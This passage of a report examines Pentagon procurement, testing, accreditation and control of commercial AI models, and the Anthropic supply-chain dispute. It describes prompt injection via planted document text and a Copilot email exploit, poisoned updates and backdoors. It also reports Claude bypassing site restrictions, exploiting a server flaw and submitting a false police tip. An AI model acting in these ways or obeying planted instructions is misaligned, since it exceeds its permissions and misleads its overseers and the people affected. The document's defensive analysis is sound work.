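A bill by Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand would close much of this gap for the largest suppliers. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reported in October that the bill would cover companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to other conditions. These companies would have to tell the Pentagon who has access to their weights and training, and report past sabotage and cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without prompting. They would have 72 hours to report national security incidents, such as stolen weights, and seven days to report serious vulnerabilities or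 worrying behaviour. They would also have to confirm at least every 90 days that their information is still accurate.

The bill seems to be aimed at the right companies, since the Pentagon made agreements worth up to $200 million each with four leading developers in 2025. But a small labelling firm or the maintainers of a free software library would fall far below the threshold, and recent attackers got in through suppliers of that kind. The bill would also create a detailed record of each developer's weak points, which the Pentagon would have to protect.

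### From requirement to retest

A right to test is of little use unless the agency knows what result it would reject. An agency buying the hypothetical classifier that sorts vehicles in drone video, for example, first has to define "recognises missile launchers" in measurable terms, such as missing no more than 1 in 100 launchers filmed in daylight, over open country, from below 3,000 metres. The agency also needs a separate limit on how often the model labels lorries as launchers, because that mistake could lead to an attack on the wrong vehicle.

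The agency then assembles a test set that matches those conditions. It should use its own pictures and keep them from the supplier, since a model trained on the test pictures will score higher than it would on new ones. The pictures must also be independent of one another. Three hundred frames from one video are statistically closer to one trial than to 300, because they show the same launcher in the same light, and a model that recognises it in one frame will probably recognise it in the rest.

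The agency should fix the pass mark before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, staff under pressure to deliver may decide that a disappointing score is good enough. With a language model, the agency also needs to define what counts as a failure. For a tool that drafts intelligence reports, a failure could be any statement that the source material does not support. Two analysts could mark each draft, with a third settling disagreements.

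Ordinary trials estimate how often a model fails in normal use. Adversarial testing looks for inputs that make it fail, as an enemy would. Testers might paint patterns on vehicles, hide instructions in documents or try to talk an agent into deleting files. They should invent new attacks as well as replay known ones, because in CAISI's tests GLM-5.2 withstood the known attacks but not the new ones. The results show which weaknesses testers can find with a given amount of effort, but they don't give a failure rate, because testers choose the hardest inputs they can find.

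According to the Congressional Research Service, under Section 1507 of the 2026 act the Secretary of Defense must give Congress a certification before eliminating certain cyber assessment teams that support operational testing.

The agency must test again when the supplier replaces the weights, an engineer converts them to lower precision, or a commander wants to use the classifier at night. It should rerun the old tests to find anything that has got worse, and add new pictures, because engineers who know which pictures a model got wrong can tune the next version to get those right.

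### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose the classifier passes 300 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1 per cent, the chance of this would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9 per cent, and a higher failure rate would make it even less likely. The result therefore puts an upper bound of about 1 per cent on the failure rate, with 95 per cent confidence.

Dividing three by the number of clean trials gives a good approximation of the bound.

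| Independent trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |
| 30,000 | About 0.01% |

To support the same 1 per cent bound, the agency would need more trials if the model failed any of them: 473 with one failure and 628 with two.

The test can also reject models that meet the requirement. A classifier with a true failure rate of 0.5 per cent, half the rate the agency allows, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. An agency that wants to accept such models reliably should plan a longer test that allows a few failures.

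Repeated attempts create the opposite problem. A model that fails 1 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of passing any one test. If the supplier submits ten equally unreliable versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 40 per cent. The agency should therefore record every attempt and require a longer test after a failure.

The bound applies only to inputs like those in the test. A test on three hundred daylight pictures of open country provides no bound for snow, cities or darkness. A model with the red-triangle backdoor could also pass every trial, and more trials of the same kind would not reveal the backdoor.

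Whether a 1 per cent error rate is acceptable depends on the use. If each of GenAI.mil's roughly 500,000 regular users sent one request a day and 1 per cent of the answers were wrong, the platform would give about 5,000 wrong answers a day. Most would be harmless in an office where someone reads the draft, but the same rate could be unacceptable for choosing targets.

### Pre-release access and outside auditors

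Government testers can find some problems before a model reaches any customer. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI, access to major new models before and after release.

Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that called for a voluntary framework under which the government could see leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. That same month, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The article calls the result a licensing system in practice.

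Outsiders know little about what the government checks. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that the administration was developing secret safety measures with the companies and that lawmakers had attacked its "ad-hoc" approach. The Information reported in November that officials were refusing to release information on the testing framework. Keeping some tests secret makes sense, because developers could otherwise train their models to pass them. But a defence programme cannot tell which tests it still has to run unless it knows at least which subjects the testers covered.

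Thirty days is enough time for thousands of automated trials and a fair amount of adversarial testing, but not for auditing trillions of tokens of training data. An agency may also later install a different version from the one CAISI tested. Pre-release access is therefore most useful to a defence buyer as an early warning.

Outside auditors could check what a test of the finished model cannot reveal, such as who may alter the training data. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026 that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer of Grok.

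*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company agreed to hire an outside auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026, though the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, when the companies also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance.

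The value of the audits will depend largely on what the auditors may examine and who sees their reports. A company that hires its own auditor can choose a lenient one or define the task narrowly. Companies also hire their own financial auditors, but under much stricter law. A defence agency would benefit most from an audit that covers access to weights, changes to training data and the separation of staff duties, with the findings available to cleared government officials. The announced deadlines do not guarantee that audits will cover these areas or that officials will see the findings.

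The accord also does not cover some of the Pentagon's suppliers. In May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks, Vincent reported. Four of them (Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the accord. The other four have no auditor commitment. They are the developer Reflection and three large cloud companies, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, which could host other developers' models.

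### Speed against depth

One argument for buying quickly is that delay can weaken security. Staff who have no approved tool may paste sensitive text into an unapproved one, which is presumably why Congress asked for a review of unauthorised AI. Long approvals, such as ChatGPT's six-month wait to join GenAI.mil, can also leave an agency with an old model that is easier to hijack than its successor. Congress has also pressed for faster approvals through Section 1521 of the 2026 act, which, according to the Congressional Research Service's summary, requires mandatory timelines for officials who authorise cloud-hosted services.

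Mistakes become harder to reverse once people depend on a system, and stolen secrets cannot be recovered at all. Maven, for example, has already replaced several older tools, so if a serious flaw were found in it after approval, commanders would have to choose between a suspect system and a much slower way of working.

Buying AI quickly and checking it thoroughly conflict less than people often suggest, because the slowest checks don't have to start again with every model. An agency can examine a developer's owners, staff access and data suppliers once and then update the findings. It can build a test set before it needs one and run most of the set on a new version within hours or days. This preparation could let it approve a drafting assistant quickly and spend its scarce experts' time on agents and targeting systems, whereas an unprepared agency can meet a short deadline only by checking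 less.

That preparation takes money and skilled people long before a particular purchase can justify them. Congress gave this work to the Section 1533 team, which makes the lack of a published assessment framework more worrying than a missed reporting date. Until a framework is published, each programme office has to write its own tests and negotiate its own contract terms, and the offices with the least expertise are likely to accept whatever the supplier offers.

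## Running a third-party model inside a classified system

After a model passes its acceptance tests, the agency still has to decide which network it will run on, which data it can access and what it is allowed to do. Those decisions create risks that testing the model alone cannot reveal.

### Accreditation and the impact levels

Accreditation is a senior official's decision on whether a system may operate with information of a given sensitivity. The official reads the evidence about the system's defences and either accepts the remaining risk or refuses. The Pentagon calls an approval an authority to operate, which has traditionally lasted up to three years. The decision covers the whole system, including its servers, user accounts and connections, so a model approved for one network needs a new decision before it runs on another.

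Cloud systems need two approvals. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the Pentagon's IT, gives a cloud provider a provisional authorisation for a service. The programme office that wants to use the service must then get its own system authorised. AWS calls its provisional authorisation reusable because it shortens each customer's assessment, but it does not replace that assessment.

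The Pentagon sorts cloud services by impact level. The descriptions below combine Compass IT Compliance's *Understanding DoD Impact Levels for Cloud Security* with the security baselines in DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025).

| Impact level | Information | Security baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public, or not critical to a mission | FedRAMP Moderate |
| 4 | Sensitive but unclassified | At least FedRAMP Moderate, with Pentagon additions |
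| 5 | More sensitive unclassified information, including unclassified national security systems | FedRAMP High for national security systems, with Pentagon additions |
| 6 | Classified, up to Secret | FedRAMP High, with Pentagon additions and a further set of controls for classified data |
| "7" | Above Secret | Separate rules |

The Pentagon has no cloud Impact Level 1, and it merged Level 3 into Level 4. Officials use "Level 7" as a semi-official label for the most highly classified systems, but DISA's guide does not cover it. The largest practical step is from Level 5 to Level 6. According to Coalfire's *DoD Cloud Computing Impact Level 6*, every site that holds Level 6 data must have cloud infrastructure dedicated to classified work, so a provider cannot simply set aside part of its commercial data centre.

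Claude's June 2025 authorisation covered Levels 4 and 5. The eight companies that reached agreements with the Pentagon in May 2026 are approved for Levels 6 and 7 (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026). The Pentagon did not say when their models would be available on those networks, and some of the companies were still finalising contracts.

Responsibility for security depends on what the agency rents. If it rents bare servers and installs a model itself, it must secure the operating system and everything above it. If it rents a finished chatbot, the provider secures almost all of it. DISA requires a written agreement that divides the duties for hardware, operating systems and applications, but none of these categories obviously includes a model's behaviour. A careful programme office would therefore add who tests new versions, who reads the prompt logs,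 and who can take the model out of service at any hour.

### Moving to an isolated network

American agencies handle Secret and Top Secret information on networks that have no ordinary connection to the internet. A commercial model moved to one of these networks loses web search and automatic updates. The developer also stops receiving the usage data it would use to find faults, so users have to report them through cleared staff.

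The model may also lose some of its protection. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described three layers of protection in the commercial version of Claude: training the model to behave as people intend, safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene, and a usage policy that users must accept. Only the training is in the weights, so it stays with the model wherever it is deployed. Claude Gov's monitor cannot intervene, and Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing the usage policy on Pentagon systems.

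An agency partly wants this, since a filter built for the public could block an analyst legitimately studying a nerve agent. But the agency then has to test the configuration it will run and supply any missing safeguards itself.

Claude Gov is the best-documented example of how control passes from one organisation to another. The table's description of what Anthropic can and cannot do comes from the court's findings. The entries for cloud providers and contractors are partly inferred from their role in running the machines.

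| Stage | Who can see the prompts | Who can change the model | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic, which writes or collects them | Anthropic | Anthropic, by not releasing it |
| Testing before use | The Pentagon and the cloud provider | Anthropic, by training another in response to feedback | The Pentagon, by refusing approval |
| Operation | The Pentagon, and perhaps the cloud provider or prime contractor; Anthropic cannot | Anthropic cannot; whoever runs the machines could replace the files | The Pentagon, or whoever runs the machines for it; Anthropic cannot |
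| Replacement by a new version | The Pentagon and the cloud provider, during new tests | Anthropic, which trains the replacement | The Pentagon, by keeping the old version; Anthropic, by not supplying a new one |

Anthropic's unrebutted evidence on these points comes mainly from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector, who has an obvious interest in the answer. But the government's lawyers relied on his account of the testing in their own argument. A cloud provider's engineers would be better placed than Anthropic's to interfere during an operation, although they came up much less in the dispute.

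### Hostile instructions in documents

A language model receives the user's request, the agency's standing instructions and any retrieved documents as one sequence of tokens. Nothing in that sequence reliably separates text to obey from text to analyse. The model may therefore obey a sentence in a document, such as "leave the following unit out of your summary", which is how indirect prompt injection works.

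Database programmers faced a similar problem when attackers typed commands into web forms. They largely solved it by sending commands and data to the database separately, so that the database never runs data as commands. Current language models have no equivalent separation. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully fixed in that way, and advised organisations to assume when designing systems that some attacks will succeed.

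Intelligence agencies are unusually exposed to prompt injection because they deliberately collect their opponents' documents. Staff copy seized hard drives, intercepted emails and foreign web pages onto classified networks for analysis. An enemy who expects an AI model to read this material can plant instructions in it, perhaps in white text on a white page. Isolating the network doesn't prevent this, because the agency itself brings the text in.

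In 2025, researchers at Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a commercial office assistant that can read its user's mail and files. An attacker could send an employee one email containing hidden instructions. The employee only had to ask Copilot an unrelated question later, and Copilot could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and send internal data to the attacker's server. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no customers who had been harmed.

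That final step would fail on a network with no route to the attacker's server. But the model could still give a distorted answer, which may suit an enemy better. An analyst who reads that a brigade is short of fuel has no reason to suspect that the model wrote this because of an instruction in an intercepted file. Stolen information might also leave the network later in a report that the agency shares with an ally.

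Even a small failure rate matters when an enemy can try repeatedly. If a model follows 1 per cent of planted instructions and an enemy plants one in each of 100 documents, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent, assuming the attempts are independent.

CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 suggest that models have become harder to hijack, but researchers keep breaking the defences. In October 2025 a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attacked 12 published defences, adapting its methods to each one. The team got past most of them more than 90 per cent of the time, although their designers had reported very low success rates for attackers.

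Agencies can reduce the danger without relying on the model to recognise an attack. They can convert incoming files to plain text and remove anything a human reader would not see. They can also have one model, with no tools, read the hostile document and fill in a fixed form with fields such as unit, place and date, then pass only the form to a second model that has tools. The form leaves little room for an instruction hidden in the document to reach the second model. A false date could still get through, so an analyst should read the original before relying on the form for an important judgement.

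### Information that crosses classification levels

In 1973 David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, working on a US Air Force project, set out two rules that still underlie the design of classified computers. A person may not read information above their clearance, and a program may not write information from a higher level into a file at a lower one. Ordinary software can follow both rules by labelling each file. But a language model blends its sources into new sentences, and there is no dependable way to tell which source each word came from.

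The cautious solution is to give every answer the highest classification of anything the model read to produce it. If an assistant reads 50 unclassified articles and one Secret report, its whole answer becomes Secret. This is safe, but it quickly leads to overclassification, which leaves an officer who needs to brief a police force or an ally with a document they cannot share. A tempting workaround is to ask the model which sentences are unclassified.

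A model is bad at judging whether its output reveals classified information. Suppose a Secret report says that an intercepted phone call placed a warship in port on Tuesday, and the model writes only that the ship was in port on Tuesday. That sentence reveals nothing secret if newspapers had printed a photograph of the ship there, but if the call was the only evidence, the enemy could infer that someone is listening. The sentence is the same in both cases, so a person who knows the sources has to decide whether it reveals a secret.

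Agencies use devices called guards to check files that move from a classified network to a less classified one. A guard can look for classification markings, listed words and forbidden file types. These checks work less well on a model's summaries, because paraphrasing often removes the markings and the listed words.

People with the same clearance can have different permissions. An analyst cleared to Top Secret is allowed to see only the programmes that their job requires. The retrieval system should check the analyst's permissions first and pass the model only the documents that the analyst is allowed to see. If an agency instead gives the model everything and instructs it to withhold some of the material, a persistent user may be able to talk the model into revealing it without anyone noticing. The model also should not carry notes from one analyst's conversation into another's, because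 the second analyst may not be allowed to see them.

Harmless documents can become sensitive in combination. US classification rules allow officials to classify a compilation of unclassified facts if together they reveal something that none reveals alone. For example, delivery schedules, hotel bookings and a training calendar might together reveal the date of a deployment. People used to need days to work this out, but an assistant that can search thousands of files may do it in response to a casual question on an unclassified system. Permission checks do not catch this, because the user is allowed to read each document.

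### Classified data absorbed by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on secret reports puts some of their content into the weights. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted more than 600 passages of training text, word for word, from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, including some that had appeared in only one training document. Two years later a team including Carlini spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 memorised passages. Both experiments recovered web text from the models' original training. An agency's fine-tuning set is much smaller, and engineers often train on it several times, which tends to increase memorisation.

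A retrieval system can block documents that a user is not cleared to see, but there is no equivalent access check on what a fine-tuned model has memorised, so anyone who can query the model may be able to extract it. The agency should therefore give the weights the same classification as the most highly classified document in the training set, and limit access to people cleared for every document in that set.

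Fine-tuning a separate model for each level of access quickly becomes impractical where access is divided by programme. With five secret programmes, and analysts who may belong to any combination of them, an agency would need up to 31 models (2^5 − 1). Small add-on files of weights, one for each programme, would cut the storage needed, but engineers would still have to load the correct add-ons for each user and test how they behave together.

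Information is also difficult to delete from a fine-tuned model. If an agency finds that a source was fabricated, or that a report should never have been in the collection, it can remove the report from a search index in minutes. But to be confident that the report no longer influences a fine-tuned model, the agency has to retrain from the earlier weights without it. Researchers have proposed quicker "unlearning" methods, but information that seems to be gone can sometimes be recovered by asking different questions or training the model a little more.

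Most agencies would do better to fine-tune for style, format and vocabulary, using carefully chosen or invented examples, and keep secret facts in a database that the model can search. Fine-tuning on the secrets themselves makes more sense for something like a sonar classifier, which has to learn the patterns in that data and outputs only a short label.

### Tools and permissions

An agent can act on its own mistakes, while a model that only writes text needs a person to act on them. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 142 studies, defines six levels of autonomy for AI models that write software. The levels apply fairly well to other office work.

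| Level | What the AI does | What a person still approves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Suggests the next few words or lines | Each suggestion |
| 1 | Writes a fragment on request | Whether to use it |
| 2 | Proposes changes across many files | Each set of changes |
| 3 | Runs commands, installs packages and uses other tools | Individual commands or risky steps, while supervising |
| 4 | Plans, carries out and tests a whole task | The finished result |
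| 5 | Starts tasks on its own | The rules it works under, and exceptions |

The risk rises sharply at Level 3, where a flaw can affect the user's machine and connected services, and again at Level 4, where it can reach shared systems before anyone has checked. The same product can run at Level 2 or Level 4 depending on how its owner configures it, so an accreditation that names only the product omits the most important setting, which is the level at which it runs.

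Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) gives examples of unintended actions Claude took on real websites. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web tool. Federal, state and local government agencies ran some of the sites. Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the cyber security incidents it had reported in July and September.

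In one case, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, was making up and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It filled in a form on a Philadelphia site about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about one of them. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of this only when Anthropic told them in October. They found that the tip had been marked as spam and had never reached investigators.

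Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour to what it calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company is changing its training to make this less likely and has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Selected examples like these do not show how often Claude fails in this way, and none of them involved Claude Gov or a classified network.

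They are still relevant to defence because classified networks are full of restrictions. Even without an enemy involved, an agent that cannot open a file it needs for a task might look for a copy in a shared folder whose owner set the permissions carelessly. Isolation would have kept Claude away from the Philadelphia site, but military networks have their own forms for ordering parts, changing personnel records and requesting flights.

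Agencies publish little about how they configure AI agents, but their general security rules apply to agents too. DISA requires Pentagon systems to follow the security controls in a NIST catalogue, which include giving each account only the access it needs, dividing sensitive duties between people, and recording what accounts do. In August 2025 NIST proposed additions for AI, including separate sets of controls for single agents and groups of agents.

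Under least access, an agent has its own account instead of using its user's. An officer may be able to read 40 folders and delete files in ten of them, but an agent preparing a fuel report only needs to read two folders and write one file. Its access should end when the task does. Ordinary software outside the model has to enforce these limits, because an agent that works around obstacles may also work around an instruction in its prompt. Jha and colleagues found that most proposed defences still rely on a model's judgement.

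Logs should record the documents the agent read, the commands it issued and the results, and should be stored on a machine that the agent cannot alter. Investigators can then trace a strange action back to a hostile document. Because the logs will contain secrets from many sources, they need at least as much protection as the most sensitive of those secrets. They are also of limited use if nobody reads them, as the delay in Philadelphia suggests.

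Human approval works better when the request states exactly what the agent will do. An officer asked "Order 4,000 rounds for delivery to Depot 6 on 12 May?" has a chance to notice that the unit asked for 400, but is likely to approve "Complete the supply request?" quickly. An officer who receives 200 requests a day and spends 30 seconds on each needs 100 minutes to review them, and will probably soon start approving without reading. It is better to let an agent take harmless, reversible actions without approval and to require approval for actions that send information elsewhere, delete records or commit people and equipment.

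### Code written by third-party models

A model can affect a classified system without running on it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that defence contractors supply the government with products that contain Claude and products made with Anthropic's technology to various degrees. A contractor's programmers may use a commercial model in an ordinary office to write code that is then installed on a classified network or in a weapon.

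People can read code but not model weights, so an agency might reasonably accept code written by a model it would never install, provided someone competent checks the code. Reviewers have several methods, but each misses some problems.

| What reviewers want to know | How they can check | What may get through |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code contain known types of flaw? | Automated scanners | Errors of logic, such as a missing check on who is logged in |
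| Does it do what the contract requires? | Tests written by someone else | Behaviour on inputs that nobody tested |
| Are its packages genuine? | An approved list, with hashes | An approved package that was already compromised |
| Has anyone hidden a backdoor in it? | Careful reading by experienced programmers | A backdoor that looks like an ordinary mistake |
| Which model wrote it? | The contractor's records | Use that a programmer did not record |

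The last gap weakens the ban on DeepSeek's models. The ban presumably covers using them to write code for a Pentagon contract, but a reviewer cannot reliably tell from the finished program which model wrote it. The choice of model could matter, since CrowdStrike found that political wording in a prompt could make DeepSeek-R1's code less secure.

Jha and colleagues cite research in which programmers with AI assistants wrote less secure code than those without, but felt more confident about its security. They also cite an audit of 200 applications built mainly by AI, more than 90 per cent of which had at least one vulnerability. That figure is hard to interpret without the rate for similar applications written by people, and many AI-built applications are made by amateurs. Models have improved a great deal since the earlier experiments, but the overconfidence may last longer because it is the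 programmers' own.

Models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. An attacker who notices a name that models often invent can publish a malicious package under that name and wait for someone to install it. Contractors can prevent this fairly easily by restricting their build systems to an internal collection of packages that staff have checked.

The amount of code is a harder problem. By a common rule of thumb, a reviewer loses concentration above about 400 lines an hour. If an agent produces 10,000 lines in a day, one careful reading at that rate takes 25 hours. A contractor can hire more reviewers, have the agent write less, or use another model for the first reading. A second model will catch many mistakes, but it may miss some of the same ones as the first if both learned from similar data. Text hidden in the code could also mislead it.

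Even experts can miss deliberate sabotage when they read code. In 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool included in many versions of Linux, after noticing that logins took about half a second longer than usual. Someone using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years becoming a trusted maintainer and had hidden much of the malicious code in files that looked like test data.

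For the most critical software, engineers can prove mathematically that a program meets a precise description of what it should do. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried this in a programme called HACMS, which ended in 2017. Its teams rebuilt important software on an unmanned helicopter around a small operating system core that had been proven in this way. Professional attackers, even when given access to one part of the system, could not reach the flight controls from there. A proof holds regardless of who or what wrote the program, so the method is attractive for AI-written code. However, a proof is only as good as the description, and "recognises a missile launcher" is far harder to describe precisely than "never writes outside this block of memory".

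### Frequent updates or a frozen version

The risk from updates became the government's main remaining argument about Claude's technology. In a declaration of 24 March 2026, Emil Michael no longer claimed that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation, and discussed only the risk in new versions. The government's lawyers later argued that Anthropic might poison an update. The court found no basis for suspecting this of Anthropic in particular, and observed that many defence IT suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update undetected. It also noted that the Pentagon's record contained no explanation of why the Pentagon's own tests would be insufficient.

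That finding concerned Anthropic and the Pentagon's reasoning, and it does not establish that the tests would catch a poisoned update. TrojAI's results suggest the tests could easily miss one. Every developer's updates carry this risk, including those of an honest developer with a spy on its staff.

Accidental faults are more common. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users and endorse bad ideas, and began withdrawing it within days. The update had done well in automated tests, although some expert testers had felt it was slightly off. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Both companies had sent their updates to many users at once.

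Freezing a model at one version avoids the surprises that updates can cause. Its test results remain valid as long as it does the same work, its users learn where it tends to go wrong, and investigators can reproduce an old answer months later. These are large advantages for a targeting system, because a new version with the same overall score may fail on different pictures. Commanders who had learned to double-check the old version in fog might not know to double-check the new one at dusk.

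But a frozen model keeps its weaknesses. If newer models resist hijacking better, the agency doesn't benefit, and an enemy with a stolen copy can keep practising attacks on it for as long as the agency uses that model. The model also goes out of date, so a classifier trained before an enemy introduced a new launcher will keep missing it.

The longer testing takes, the older the approved version is. If a developer releases a model every eight weeks and the agency takes six weeks to approve each one, its users always have a version between six and 14 weeks old. If approval takes six months, the version they receive is about three releases behind. Defense Secretary Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 set a goal of deploying new models within 30 days of their public release. That is feasible for a drafting tool if the tests are ready beforehand, but very short for a model that helps choose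 targets.

Agencies can avoid part of the dilemma by updating the software around the model separately from its weights. Security fixes for the operating system, the loading program and the user interface do not have to wait for a new model, and delaying them leaves vulnerabilities that attackers already know about. Engineers should still run a short set of standard prompts after each update, because changing the software that runs a model can slightly alter its answers.

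When new weights arrive, the agency can run both versions on the same past work before switching. If the old and new classifiers disagree on 300 of 10,000 pictures, analysts need to check only those 300 to learn where the new version is better or worse, though they will miss the mistakes that both versions make. The agency can then give the new version to a small group of users and keep the old one installed in case it has to switch back.

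A drafting assistant on an unclassified network can take a new version every month or two on this basis, since a person reads its work and a bad release is easy to reverse. For targeting, it makes more sense to keep one version for a fixed period and replace it early only for a stated reason, such as theft of the weights, a successful new attack or a rise in errors. The programme office should write down those reasons before the system enters service and people come under pressure to keep it running.

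## When a supplier limits how its model may be used

A supplier can also openly cause trouble for a defence agency by refusing to let it use a model for certain purposes. In March 2026 the Pentagon treated such a refusal by Anthropic as a security risk and excluded the company from its supply chain under two separate laws. Anthropic challenged both decisions. In August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set one aside. A month later the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

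### Two limits and a new policy

By January 2026 Anthropic let the Pentagon do much more with Claude than ordinary customers could, including offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. But it had always prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, though only by contract.

The first ban covers a weapon that chooses a target and attacks it without a person making the decision. If Claude only suggests targets to an officer, who then decides, the ban presumably does not apply. It is less clear whether the ban covers a system that attacks unless an officer stops it within ten seconds.

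Anthropic gave different kinds of reasons for the two limits. It limited autonomous warfare on engineering grounds, arguing that Claude could not yet do this reliably and that a mistake could be very grave. On surveillance, it argued that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, and that the law was out of date. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, wrote that AI changes what surveillance can do in ways that existing law does not address. For instance, US agencies have bought phone location records from data brokers without a warrant. An analyst could once follow only a few people through such records, but a model could profile everyone in them.

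The Pentagon worked under these limits for about two years. In that time it cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work and, in July 2025, gave it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The disagreement began that autumn, when the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. From December, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, emailed each other draft contract language. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if they could not agree.

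On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy, telling officials in his AI strategy to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Under such a clause the Constitution, statutes and the law of war still limit what the Pentagon may do, but the supplier adds no limits of its own. Government lawyers usually decide what the law allows, often in secret. The clause matters for autonomous weapons because no US statute bans them. A 2023 Pentagon directive allows them, subject to requirements on human judgement and, for many types, approval by senior officials.

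### From ultimatum to designation

A dispute about a real operation made the negotiations worse. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes media reports, cited in the appeals court's opinion, that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about the role of Anthropic's technology in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that the episode made him doubt whether Anthropic would keep its software working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the Pentagon's record does not show whether the Anthropic executive had asked about Claude's abilities, the law or morality. Michael did not identify any attempt to stop the technology's use in the operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic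 did not object to that use.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the designation would imply that Claude is too dangerous to use, while compelling Anthropic to supply it would imply that it is essential.

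Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced on social media that he was directing the designation and that no company doing business with the US military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have stopped a bootmaker with an army contract from using Claude to answer its customers' emails. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised this wider ban.

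Michael's four-page risk assessment is dated Monday 2 March, one business day after the announcement. Hegseth signed the formal determinations on 3 March. Anthropic received letters about them on 4 March, and that morning Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Anthropic (2026) says in its brief to the appeals court that it did not receive the determination under the second statute until 19 March.

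Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. On 26 March Lin temporarily blocked the president's order and the designation before her. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation. The judges weighed what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having courts manage the Pentagon's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's online case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. MeriTalk reported that the remaining designation kept contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts.

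### The two exclusion statutes

Anthropic needed two lawsuits because Congress has written two similar laws for excluding risky suppliers and has given each its own route to court.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | The defence act for 2011 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate it |
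| With what result | Surveillance, denial, disruption or other degrading of the system | Surveillance, denial, disruption or other manipulation of the product or its data |
| What the law protects | National security systems | A wider range of information technology |
| Written findings | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same, plus the kinds of exclusion the agency may use |
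| Other steps | Consultation with procurement officials, a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, and an explanation to Congress of the milder measures considered | A recommendation from the agency's acquisition and information chiefs, and notice to Congress |
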